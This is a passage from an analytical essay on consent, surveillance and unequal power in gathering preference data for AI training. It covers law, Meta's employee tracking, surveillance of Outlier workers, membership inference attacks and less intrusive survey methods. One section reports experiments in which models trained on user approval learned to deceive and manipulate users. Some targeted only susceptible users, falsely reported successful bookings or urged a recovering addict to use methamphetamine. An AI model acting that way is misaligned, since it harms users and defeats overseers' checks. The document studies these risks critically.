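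Recordings can also capture people who never agreed to them. Google warns that Gemini can activate by accident when it detects something like "Hey Google", and that recordings may begin a few seconds before activation. Google says it uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce accidental activations. A visitor who says something similar in the student's kitchen could therefore end up in the data, and the student can't consent for the visitor.

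Some US states require everyone on a private call to agree before anyone records it. A similar rule for screen recorders would be hard to satisfy. If the student exchanges messages with 20 people in a month, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is about 12% (0.9²⁰). Software could leave out the people who refuse, but it would have to recognise their words wherever they appeared, including when someone else quoted them.

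### Research volunteers

One might reply that people already give meaningful consent to brain recording. Thousands of volunteers have worn EEG caps or lain in scanners, and presumably at least some of them knew what they were doing.

This consent is usually easier to give in research than when using a consumer product. The researchers choose what volunteers will see, so they can describe it beforehand. In the study of AI-generated images, participants rated pictures in a fixed series of trials, and their private messages never appeared on the screen. A session ends after an hour or two. Volunteers can usually leave early and lose at most some of their payment, and an ethics committee with no stake in the results has normally reviewed the plan.

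A company that records its users all year has none of these limits unless it adopts them. It doesn't know what will appear on their screens, it profits from collecting more data, and its users may depend on the product. Consent to an hour in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that millions of people could consent to wearing a similar sensor at home.

Laboratory consent is still imperfect, because the volunteers can't foresee later uses either. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, allow people to consent to certain areas of scientific research when the exact purpose isn't yet known, provided the research follows recognised ethical standards. A volunteer who consents this way partly trusts whoever reviews the later studies, but a user who accepts a company's open-ended terms usually has no independent reviewer to trust.

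### Withdrawal after training

Suppose the student agrees to the webcam and changes her mind three months later. The company can delete her recordings, but this doesn't remove their effect on a model it has already trained on them.

Deleting her file does not remove its influence on the model. If the model were an average of 1,000 ratings, the company could subtract hers and recalculate, but training adjusts a neural network step by step, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. To be sure of removing her data's influence, the company would have to go back to a copy of the model from before her data was used and repeat the rest of the training without it. Researchers are working on approximations that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to check that these remove all of the influence.

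Opting out or deleting chats does not always remove data a company has already collected. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user turns training off, their data stays in models already trained and in training already under way, but Anthropic stops using their stored chats in later training runs. OpenAI promises only to leave new conversations out of training. Google keeps chats that its human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because it has already disconnected them from the user's account.

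Under that last policy, two protections conflict. Removing a person's name from a recording makes it harder for others to identify her, but also harder for the company to find the recording if she wants it back. A company could reduce the conflict by waiting a month or so before removing names from recordings or training on them, so that people have time to reconsider.

### Detecting a preference in a trained model

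One person's comparison among millions may have too small an effect to matter. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested whether an outsider could detect it. They used membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Their attack measures how much preference training changed the probability of each answer:

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

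Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. π_θ is the probability the trained model assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability the model assigned to it before preference training. If training doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, Δρ is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. For a comparison outside the training data, Δρ might be only 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The attacker guesses that comparisons with a high Δρ were in the training data.

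They tried the attack on models trained with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, and with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model. The scores below are for Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score of 0.93 means that, given one comparison from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranks the training comparison higher 93% of the time.

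| Comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on Stack Exchange, preferred by votes | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews, preferred if positive | 0.56 | 0.51 |

With PPO, only the reward model trains directly on the comparisons, which probably explains why the attack on the language model barely worked. But the company also has the reward model, which Feng and colleagues did not attack.

The film-review task was easy enough that Mistral quickly learned the general rule, and memorising examples would have helped it little. A much smaller model, GPT-2, was more exposed on the same task, with a score of 0.77 after DPO. The PPO version of Mistral also got higher reward scores than the DPO version on Stack Exchange, so the better protection didn't come with an obvious loss of performance, though PPO trains a model specifically to raise such scores.

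*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) adapted a stronger attack, called LiRA, to comparisons. In LiRA, an attacker trains many imitation models, some with a particular record and some without, and checks which group the real model resembles more closely. The audit found privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families. Regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its examples, was one of the factors that affected the risk.

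Such attacks may be less dangerous in practice than in tests. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's effectiveness had been overstated, especially for models trained to avoid memorising. Attacks are also less reliable when few of the records an attacker tries were in the training data. Suppose an attack catches 85% of training comparisons and wrongly flags 15% of the others, which is roughly what a score of 0.93 allows. If an attacker tries 10,000 comparisons and only 100 were in the training data, the attack flags 85 of those and 1,485 others, so only about 5% of the flagged comparisons were in the training data.

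The attacker also needs the text of the comparison, the model's probabilities and preferably a copy of the original model. Outsiders lack much of this for ChatGPT or Claude. The same technique could help the student, who has her own chats and might want to check whether a company trained on them after she refused.

Deleting names or files won't stop these attacks. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that even fine-tuning with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise, did not sufficiently prevent an attack like Feng and colleagues'. When the model was trained on artificial comparisons produced with differential privacy, the attack did little better than guessing.

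### Wishes about being measured are preferences too

The student's wish not to be filmed is itself one of her preferences, so the need for her consent is not just an outside constraint on how well a system can learn what she wants. If an aligned system is one that serves her preferences, a system that learns by overriding this wish is to that extent misaligned, however good its drafts are.

Suppose a user values the drafts from a camera-trained assistant at 3 and those from an ordinary assistant at 2, but her objection to the camera subtracts 2 from the first. Overall, the camera-trained assistant is worth 1 to her and the ordinary one is worth 2. A reward model that scores only the drafts would rank the camera-trained assistant higher, because her objection isn't a feature of any draft.

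The hardest case is someone who objects to the recording but welcomes the result. Imagine that the student refused the webcam, the company filmed her anyway, and she is delighted with her new drafts. When she finds out, she might say that the drafts are excellent and that the company should not have filmed her. She can consistently hold both views, just as someone can love a present and resent that the giver read her diary to choose it. Her delight is evidence about the drafts, but the company still frustrated her preference not to be filmed.

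She might instead say that she is glad the company filmed her. Perhaps she had refused only because she thought the camera would be useless. In that case, the recording may match what she endorses on reflection. But the company didn't know this when it switched on the camera. If it filmed everyone who might later approve, it would also film people who would never approve.

If she never finds out about the measurement, she keeps giving the drafts a thumbs-up, and every measure of her satisfaction with them improves. The company could then override her wishes for years without seeing a problem in its data. To learn that she objects, it has to ask her about the measurement as well as the drafts.

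The argument shows that there is a reason against overriding an objection, but other interests may outweigh it, as when a company monitors conversations for planned attacks. Her refusal also counts in the argument as one preference to weigh against others, whereas we normally treat a refusal as a veto. On the arithmetic above, improving the drafts from 3 to 5 could justify the camera even if she still said no. Someone who thinks she has a right to refuse needs the further principle that her objection settles the matter unless there is a serious reason to override it, and that better drafts are not such a reason.

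Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, propose that assistants learn users' privacy preferences. They argue that asking users once, in advance, is inadequate because assistants continually find new uses for data. Their assistant would estimate how much each user values an action in a given context, including what data it uses and who receives them. For example, before using a user's past conversations to improve a recommendation, it would explain the benefit and the risk, and learn from the user's answer.

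This would make consent more specific and could spare people repeated permission requests. But the proposal also allows the assistant to infer privacy wishes from implicit feedback and, in more advanced systems, from physiological signals. If the student doesn't want anyone to measure her pulse, an assistant that measures it to find this out has already gone against her wishes. Behaviour is also poor evidence of what people want. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that people often share data despite saying they are worried about privacy, and that managing settings wears them out, so a tired user may click "accept" and still object. It makes more sense to start with the sensors off and ask before turning them on.

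### The law in late 2026

In Europe, companies often don't need consent to train on ordinary personal data. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using such data under the GDPR. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use the data without asking unless the person's interests and rights outweigh its own. The person can object afterwards. AI developers often rely on legitimate interest for training, although this has been legally disputed.

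On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a position that would settle the dispute largely in the developers' favour (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would allow developers to rely on legitimate interest when they build and run AI systems, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The privacy group noyb called the change "digital expropriation". White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament probably won't settle its own position until February 2027.

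The GDPR bans the use of especially sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Biometric data count as especially sensitive only when a company uses them to identify someone. A webcam that measures frowns without identifying anyone may not be covered by the ban, unless the footage reveals other sensitive data, such as a health condition.

The EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require identification, so measurements of a frown can count. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals list satisfaction as an emotion, so a university couldn't use a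 webcam to detect whether the student likes a chatbot's answers. A system that only predicted which of two answers she would pick, without inferring how she felt, might fall outside the ban.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, and those who use it have to tell the people exposed to it. Amendments in force since July 2026 delayed the main high-risk obligations for such uses by 16 months, to December 2027. They also added two bans and removed none of the rules already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory EEG study can therefore go ahead under the GDPR and research rules, but a company that tried the same decoder on its users would usually have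 to follow the Act.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states have passed laws on neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system:

| State | In force since | What the law covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain and other nerve signals, if used for identification | Consent |
| California | January 2025 | Brain and other nerve signals, but nothing inferred from non-neural data | A way to limit some uses |
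| Montana | October 2025 | Brain and other nerve signals, but not their physical effects, such as pupil dilation | Express consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Signals from the brain and spinal cord only | Consent |

Whether these laws require consent depends heavily on the sensor. In Montana, a company needs express consent to record the student's brain activity, but the neural-data law doesn't cover an eye tracker that measures her pupils, even if both are used to detect the same reaction. Colorado's law, like the GDPR, has a gap for data that isn't used to identify people, and a company can use a decoder to estimate her satisfaction without identifying her.

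UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, takes a broader approach. UNESCO's brochure on the text refers to neural data and to other data that may be used to infer mental states, which could include gaze and facial expressions. The recommendation calls for free and informed consent, and Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's UK commission, highlights its warning against using neurotechnology to monitor or profile employees. The recommendation isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* points out, so anyone measured by an eye tracker in Montana would still have to rely on other laws.

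## Unequal power between the people measured and those who measure

A law that requires consent does little for someone who can't afford to refuse. Suppose the student takes a part-time job rating chatbot answers, and the company insists on recording her screen. She accepts because she needs the money for rent. The company also knows more than she does, since it can watch her work but she can't see the model it trains or what it infers about her. It has most of the control too, because it decides what to use the recordings for.

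When people depend on a job, their acceptance of being recorded is hard to interpret. If the job pays €600 a month, a worker who minds the recorder as much as losing €50 will accept it, and so will one who minds it as much as losing €500. Both click the same button, so the company can't tell them apart. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that people don't mind the recording, or only that they have no better job available.

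### Meta's recording of its employees

Meta's Model Capability Initiative, announced to US staff in April 2026, is a clear case of dependence. The software logged keystrokes and mouse movements in certain work apps and websites and took periodic screenshots for context, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

In Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, a spokesperson said AI agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Meta's models were good at coding but still struggled with interface elements like dropdown menus. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

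Learning how people use computers is related to learning what they want, but the aims differ. A recording of an employee picking a meeting date from a menu can teach an agent to pick dates, but it doesn't show whether she wanted the meeting. The same recordings could provide preference data, such as which emails she answers first or which of two drafts she sends. Once a company has the recordings, employees depend on it to keep to the original purpose.

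When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The software could observe Gmail, so he suggested that anyone concerned avoid checking personal email at work. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews and had safeguards for sensitive content. That same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Employees had to decide whether to object without knowing if they would keep their jobs, and the agents they were helping to train might eventually do those jobs.

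Many employees objected anyway. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme, as Business Standard reported, and some worried that it would capture their passwords, immigration documents or credit card details. In early June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It also let some of them request exemptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Covering an eight-hour day would have taken 16 consecutive pauses, if Meta allowed them. The petitioners kept demanding an end to the programme. Mark Zuckerberg defended it at a company meeting, arguing that AI models improve by observing skilled workers, as Quartz (2026) reported.

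Later in June, a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. According to HR Brew, the data included employees' conversations and performance data. HR Brew also cited a report that one person's tax and medical records were accessible. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and suspended the programme while it investigated. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained how it used the recordings, or whether it had trained any model on them.

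Meta had earlier said that the data was "not used for any other purpose" (quoted in Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The exposure doesn't show that Meta broke this promise, but keeping it depended on access controls that most employees could not inspect.

### The workers behind ordinary ratings

Many people who rate chatbot answers for a living have fewer alternatives than Meta's engineers, who are well paid and can often find other work. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers and argues that the AI industry relies on existing inequalities within and between countries. The research began as a study of Latin America but came to centre on Venezuela, where most of the workers Posada encountered lived. Data workers in richer countries have complaints too. The Communications Workers of America's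 *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers low wages, unpaid training and unclear standards among data workers in the United States.

In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators about Outlier, a platform where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. Scale AI runs Outlier, and Meta has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000 and names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale's customers. Each complaint is on behalf of one worker, and they raise three grievances:

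| Subject | noyb's allegation | Scale's position |
|---|---|---|
| Trackers | Outlier's pages sent identifiers and page details to services linked to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook | Scale discloses its practices, obtains consent and doesn't sell workers' personal data |
| Identity checks | Workers had to submit repeated face scans and identity documents | The checks prevent fraud |
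| Access to data | Four workers asked for their own data and got no answer | Scale disputes the complaints as a whole |

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". By early November no regulator had ruled on them.

The complaints build on research by DiPLab, a group that studies online labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis for workers. Carrer (2026) reports in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* that the two groups interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe and identified 16 tracking tools. Reuters found references to as many as 19 in the complaints. One tool, Fullstory, allegedly logged a French worker's cursor activity and keyboard input (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026).

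Some separate evidence suggests that such trackers were on the site. Ghostery's *outlier.ai*, a listing by a maker of tracker-blocking software, shows Fullstory and Facebook's advertising tracker on about half of the pages Ghostery observed. But the listing covers the whole website, including public pages, so it can't show what the trackers recorded while people were working.

Scale openly acknowledges another kind of monitoring. On some projects, software takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include other tabs, notifications and information about other people. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the company's notice about this software. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days. Workers switch the software on themselves and may refuse, but those who refuse can't do paid sessions on those projects. A single screenshot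 can be enough for Scale to suspend an account or withhold payment in severe cases.

Scale's public reply emphasised consent, but according to the notice, the company's legal basis for this monitoring under the GDPR is legitimate interest, not consent. This may be lawful, and it is arguably more candid than asking for consent from people who would lose paid work by refusing. It also means that a worker's click on the browser's "share screen" prompt only gives the software technical access.

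A rating that barely intrudes on a chatbot user's privacy can thus depend on close surveillance of someone else. Workers told DiPLab's researchers that tasks usually had a time limit of around twenty minutes. On a project with screen monitoring, one such task would produce about 20 images of the worker's screen. A company that trained its chatbot on the resulting comparison could truthfully tell users that it had never recorded their screens. An accurate measure of a method's intrusiveness would count everyone who supplied its data.

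The working conditions can also reduce fidelity. The interviewed workers said that running over the time limit halved their pay, and that they earned nothing while waiting for tasks. If the student has to choose between two long answers with one minute left, she may pick the one that looks better without checking the facts. A reward model trained on her choice could learn to favour polish over accuracy.

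Scale has a reason to monitor raters. A rater could paste both answers into another chatbot and submit its verdict, which would defeat the purpose of paying for human judgment. A screen recording might catch this. noyb says that advertising trackers ran while people worked, and it is less clear how those would help. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a noyb lawyer asking, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

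Workers also cannot assume that the data stays with their employer. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring platforms and found that all nine shared identifying details, such as names and email addresses, with third parties including Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

### How a system can learn to change people's reactions

Unequal knowledge and control matter even to someone free to stop using a chatbot. Training rewards answers that people react well to, whether those answers help or mislead them. A system can therefore improve its score by changing its users instead of serving them, even if no one intends it to.

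In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models played roles such as a therapist and a booking assistant, and learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. The booking assistant could claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. One model encouraged a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

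Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, a model could also learn to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Suppose the susceptible 2% give a thumbs-up to 30% of honest answers and 90% of manipulative ones, while for everyone else the figures are 70% and 20%. Training that rewards thumbs-ups then favours a model that manipulates only the susceptible users.

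| Strategy | Answers that get a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.2% |
| Manipulates everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

Selective manipulation gets the highest score. It adds only 1.2 percentage points, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality. A reviewer who read 100 conversations, each with a different random user, would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

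More intimate signals could make this strategy raise approval in cases where it would otherwise lower it. If the system recognises 80% of the susceptible users but also mistakes 5% of the others for them, its overall approval falls to 67.7%, which is lower than if it were honest with everyone. If a camera or a long recording cuts those mistakes to 1%, approval rises to 69.7%, and manipulation again gets more approval than honesty. However, text alone was enough for the models in the 2024 experiments.

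Williams and colleagues tried two defences, mixing safety examples into the training and having another language model filter out bad conversations. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by teaching the model subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag the trained models.

Batu El and James Zou found a similar pattern in 2025 when they trained models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 189% more disinformation. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

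Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, or fooled by different things, but some of the evidence comes from real people. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

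These experiments were short, and nobody trained a model on the participants' ratings. Still, they show that an answer can worsen a real person's judgment and earn a better rating for doing so. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that companies can release a system that gives such answers by accident.

The student would struggle to notice any of this. She sees only her own conversations, so if a chatbot calls her essay brilliant, she doesn't know what it told other people about similar essays. The company could compare the chatbot's answers across users, but only if it thought to look separately at the users who are easiest to influence.

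### Bargaining and collective data rights

Individual consent works poorly when each person's refusal has little effect. If the student refuses a monitored task, another freelancer will take it. One former Outlier worker told IrpiMedia, the Italian outlet that published Carrer's article, that she had to work fast or others would take the tasks. A worker who refused alone would lose a day's pay, while the company would lose almost nothing. If everyone on the project refused, the company would have to drop either the monitoring or the project.

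Refusing also doesn't stop a company from learning about someone. A company could train a model to guess people's moods from their typing, using data from a thousand volunteers, then apply it to a worker who never volunteered. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in 2021 that data about one person is valuable largely because of what it reveals about others, so it should be governed collectively. On this view, even if every volunteer made a free and informed choice, the other people affected by their data would still have no say.

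The Meta case gives some idea of what different remedies can achieve. Meta flatly refused an individual request to opt out. It introduced the 30-minute pauses and the exemptions after the petition, which probably helped to bring them about. The suspension came only after the internal exposure. In Europe, according to Platformer, privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from introducing the programme. This is only one company, though, and its employees had colleagues to organise with and skills that Meta needed. Freelancers who have never met would find it harder to organise a petition with 1,800 signatures.

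Several European rules give workers collective rights over data. In Germany, employers need the agreement of an employee-elected works council before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. The GDPR lets a non-profit complain on a person's behalf, as noyb did for the Outlier workers, who might not have had the money or expertise to complain themselves.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps and websites. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It bars platforms' automated systems from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, and from collecting data when the workers are neither working nor offering to work. It also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about automated monitoring. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay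 for an expert to advise the representatives.

The directive's limits on data also protect freelancers, but the right to consultation depends on having an employment relationship. noyb argues that platforms often wrongly classify workers as self-employed, which would deny them this right. Competition law may also treat freelancers who negotiate together as rival businesses fixing prices, although guidelines the European Commission issued in 2022 allow many self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively.

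American workers have fewer such protections. *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes four laws California recently passed that set basic limits on automation at work. It also covers a report on monitoring products that can collect data on workers' eye movements and voices.

Collective bargaining may not protect everyone who is measured. A union might accept eye tracking in exchange for higher pay because most members don't mind it, leaving a worker who hates it worse off. To prevent this, an agreement could set minimum terms for everyone and still let individuals refuse. A union represents its members, so it has little reason to protect friends whose messages appear on members' screens. Chatbot users rarely have an organisation to bargain for them, so they would have to rely on regulators or privacy groups.

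### The cost of not measuring some groups

Strong rights to refuse could also harm the people they protect. If a system learns only from those who agree to measurement, it may serve everyone else badly. The people with the most reason to refuse, such as migrants who fear the authorities, may be the ones whose needs developers understand least. People who can't easily speak or type could also lose out, because a bodily signal might be one of their few ways to influence a system.

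Missing data can do harm. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Commonly used face datasets contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so an obvious remedy was to add more darker-skinned faces.

But companies can exploit people's dependence when they try to make their data more representative. In 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had targeted homeless people with dark skin in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards. The scans were meant to help make a face-unlock feature work for everyone. Some of the people scanned said they hadn't understood what they were agreeing to, and Google suspended the project.

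Measuring a group also doesn't guarantee that a system will serve it. Suppose 90% of users prefer short answers and 10% prefer long ones. If a developer measures all of them and trains one chatbot on the pooled data, the chatbot will still favour short answers. The minority gains nothing from giving up its privacy unless the developer uses the data to treat its members differently. Similarly, Venezuelan data workers can supply many judgments without making chatbots better for Venezuelans, because they follow instructions about what the customer wants.

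So the counterclaim supports measuring neglected groups when the data will improve the system for them and they have some say over how the data is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, met both conditions in its work on speech recognition. It asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of labelled recordings in ten days. It kept control of the data and licenses the recordings only for uses that benefit Māori people.

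## Ways to learn preferences with less intrusion

Te Hiku Media got its recordings by asking for them. Developers can learn many preferences the same way, but answering questions takes time, and people often don't know what to mention. Better questions could help people tell developers more in the same amount of time.

### Asking the most useful questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to question people about their preferences. In this method, called generative active task elicitation, a language model writes each question based on the earlier answers. For example, if someone says they like articles about tennis, it can ask whether they follow tournaments or want to improve their serve.

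The study had 388 participants and three tasks: predicting which articles a person would read, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, and which email addresses they thought a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted or, in the article task, labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments of new cases.

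On a measure that rewards learning quickly, GPT-4's questions beat the paragraphs participants wrote in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in all three tasks, although the difference in the moral task could have been due to chance. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The study did not compare questions with clicks or screen recordings, so it doesn't show whether five minutes of questions could replace either.

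Li and colleagues only told GPT-4 to ask informative questions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, give an explicit rule. Their system, CAPE, keeps track of what kind of user it might be dealing with, $z$, and picks the question $q$ whose answer $v$ should reduce its uncertainty about $z$ the most:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_v\left[H(z \mid v)\right]$$

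Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of users like casual answers and half like formal ones. Jokes appeal to 90% of the casual users and 10% of the formal ones, while bullet points appeal to half of each group. The system starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which type the student is. Either answer about jokes would make it 90% sure of her type, reducing the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Her answer about bullet points is just as hard to predict, but it reveals nothing about her type, so the gain is zero. The system should ask about jokes, then use the answer to guess her other preferences.

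Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users, who cared about only two to four of the features it could ask about. On their scale, 0 means the final answer suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suited them as well as one written with their full profile.

| | Medicine | Maths | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
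| Five questions, chosen by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Five questions, chosen by CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Five questions therefore added only four to six points to what CAPE could achieve by assuming that the user was average. Choosing the questions well also helped only slightly, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. CAPE depended more on correlations between preferences, which it learned from other users' complete profiles. New users can answer so few questions because earlier users provided these profiles, though a developer could get them from paid volunteers instead.

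Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tried a similar rule on 848 people's real answers to the World Values Survey. Their software could choose from 131 questions, and it stopped when the best remaining question was expected to provide much less information than the first. It asked eight questions on average, and the answers improved predictions of a person's other answers 94% as much as their full record did. A standard adaptive test achieved at most 42%. But this lead amounted to only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which suggests that even the full record improved predictions by only about three points. On a second survey, about eight of 33 questions gave 62.5% of the full record's improvement.

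Asking fewer questions reduces burden, but not always intrusion. These rules favour questions whose answers reveal the most about everything else, which is part of what makes a signal intrusive. In the World Values Survey data, the main difference the software learned between people was how religious and traditional they were. Someone who answered a question about religion might not realise that they had also revealed their likely views on immigration. A developer could ask only questions relevant to the task, and show people the resulting guesses so they can correct them.

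Wording can also reduce people's tendency to overstate what they would pay. In 1999 the economists Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor explained this tendency to participants before asking how they would vote on a donation. The participants' votes closely matched those of people whose money was at stake. John List later found that a similar warning worked on ordinary buyers of sports cards but not on experienced dealers. Software could also estimate how strongly people feel by timing their answers, which is not very intrusive.

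### Correcting behavioural data with a small survey

A survey can also make better use of behaviour that a company already records. In the earlier example, the engagement log had a bias of −1.5, while the survey of 100 people was unbiased but imprecise. Suppose those 100 people agree to let the developer match their answers to their own log records. The developer can then estimate the bias and remove it:

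$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{average of the whole log} + \text{average of (answer} - \text{log record) among those surveyed}$$

With the earlier numbers, the expected result is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, which is the true value. Its precision depends on how closely people's answers and log records go together:

| Correlation between answers and log | Standard error | Survey alone would need |
|---|---|---|
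| 0 | 0.45 | 80 people |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 100 people |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 133 people |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 222 people |

If the correlation is below 0.25, this correction gives a less precise estimate than the survey alone.

The correction also assumes that the people who answer resemble everyone else. In the earlier example of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users liked 80% of answers but rated 0.5% of the answers they liked and 2% of the others, so the clicks were evenly split. A developer who knew these rates could recover the 80% by counting each thumbs-up as 200 answers and each thumbs-down as 50. The developer can't learn the rates from the clicks alone, but could estimate them by asking a random sample of users and getting most of them to reply.

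Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a large system of this kind. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers one question about how well a video matches their interests. Meta weights the replies to correct for who was asked and who answered, then trains a small model to predict them from what its main ranking system already estimates about each viewer. The ranking uses the predicted replies for everyone. Meta's older rules were right about 48.3% of the videos they identified as matches, while the new model was right about 63.2% of the videos it identified. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%.

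The survey is barely intrusive, since viewers can ignore it, but Meta still collects all the behaviour it collected before. It also predicts replies for people who chose not to answer. The improvement is mainly in fidelity, which remains limited because a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up too late. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes predicted survey replies as common in industry and warns that companies must keep checking them against real answers.

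Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to decide how far to trust engagement. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less. Before installing a camera, a company could similarly check whether adding camera data to click data improves predictions of survey answers.

### How much data a system needs

The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. To find out how much a recommender needs, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, took film ratings from about 2,500 people. They gave two recommendation methods the full data of 70% of these people but only a few ratings from each of the rest. The first method relies on the ratings of similar users, and the second describes people and films by 30 numbers each.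 The table gives the quality of the ranking for people whose ratings were withheld, where 1 is perfect:

| Ratings kept per person | Share withheld | Similar users, random ratings | Similar users, most-rated films | 30 numbers, random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.681 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.721 | 0.746 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.794 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.762 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
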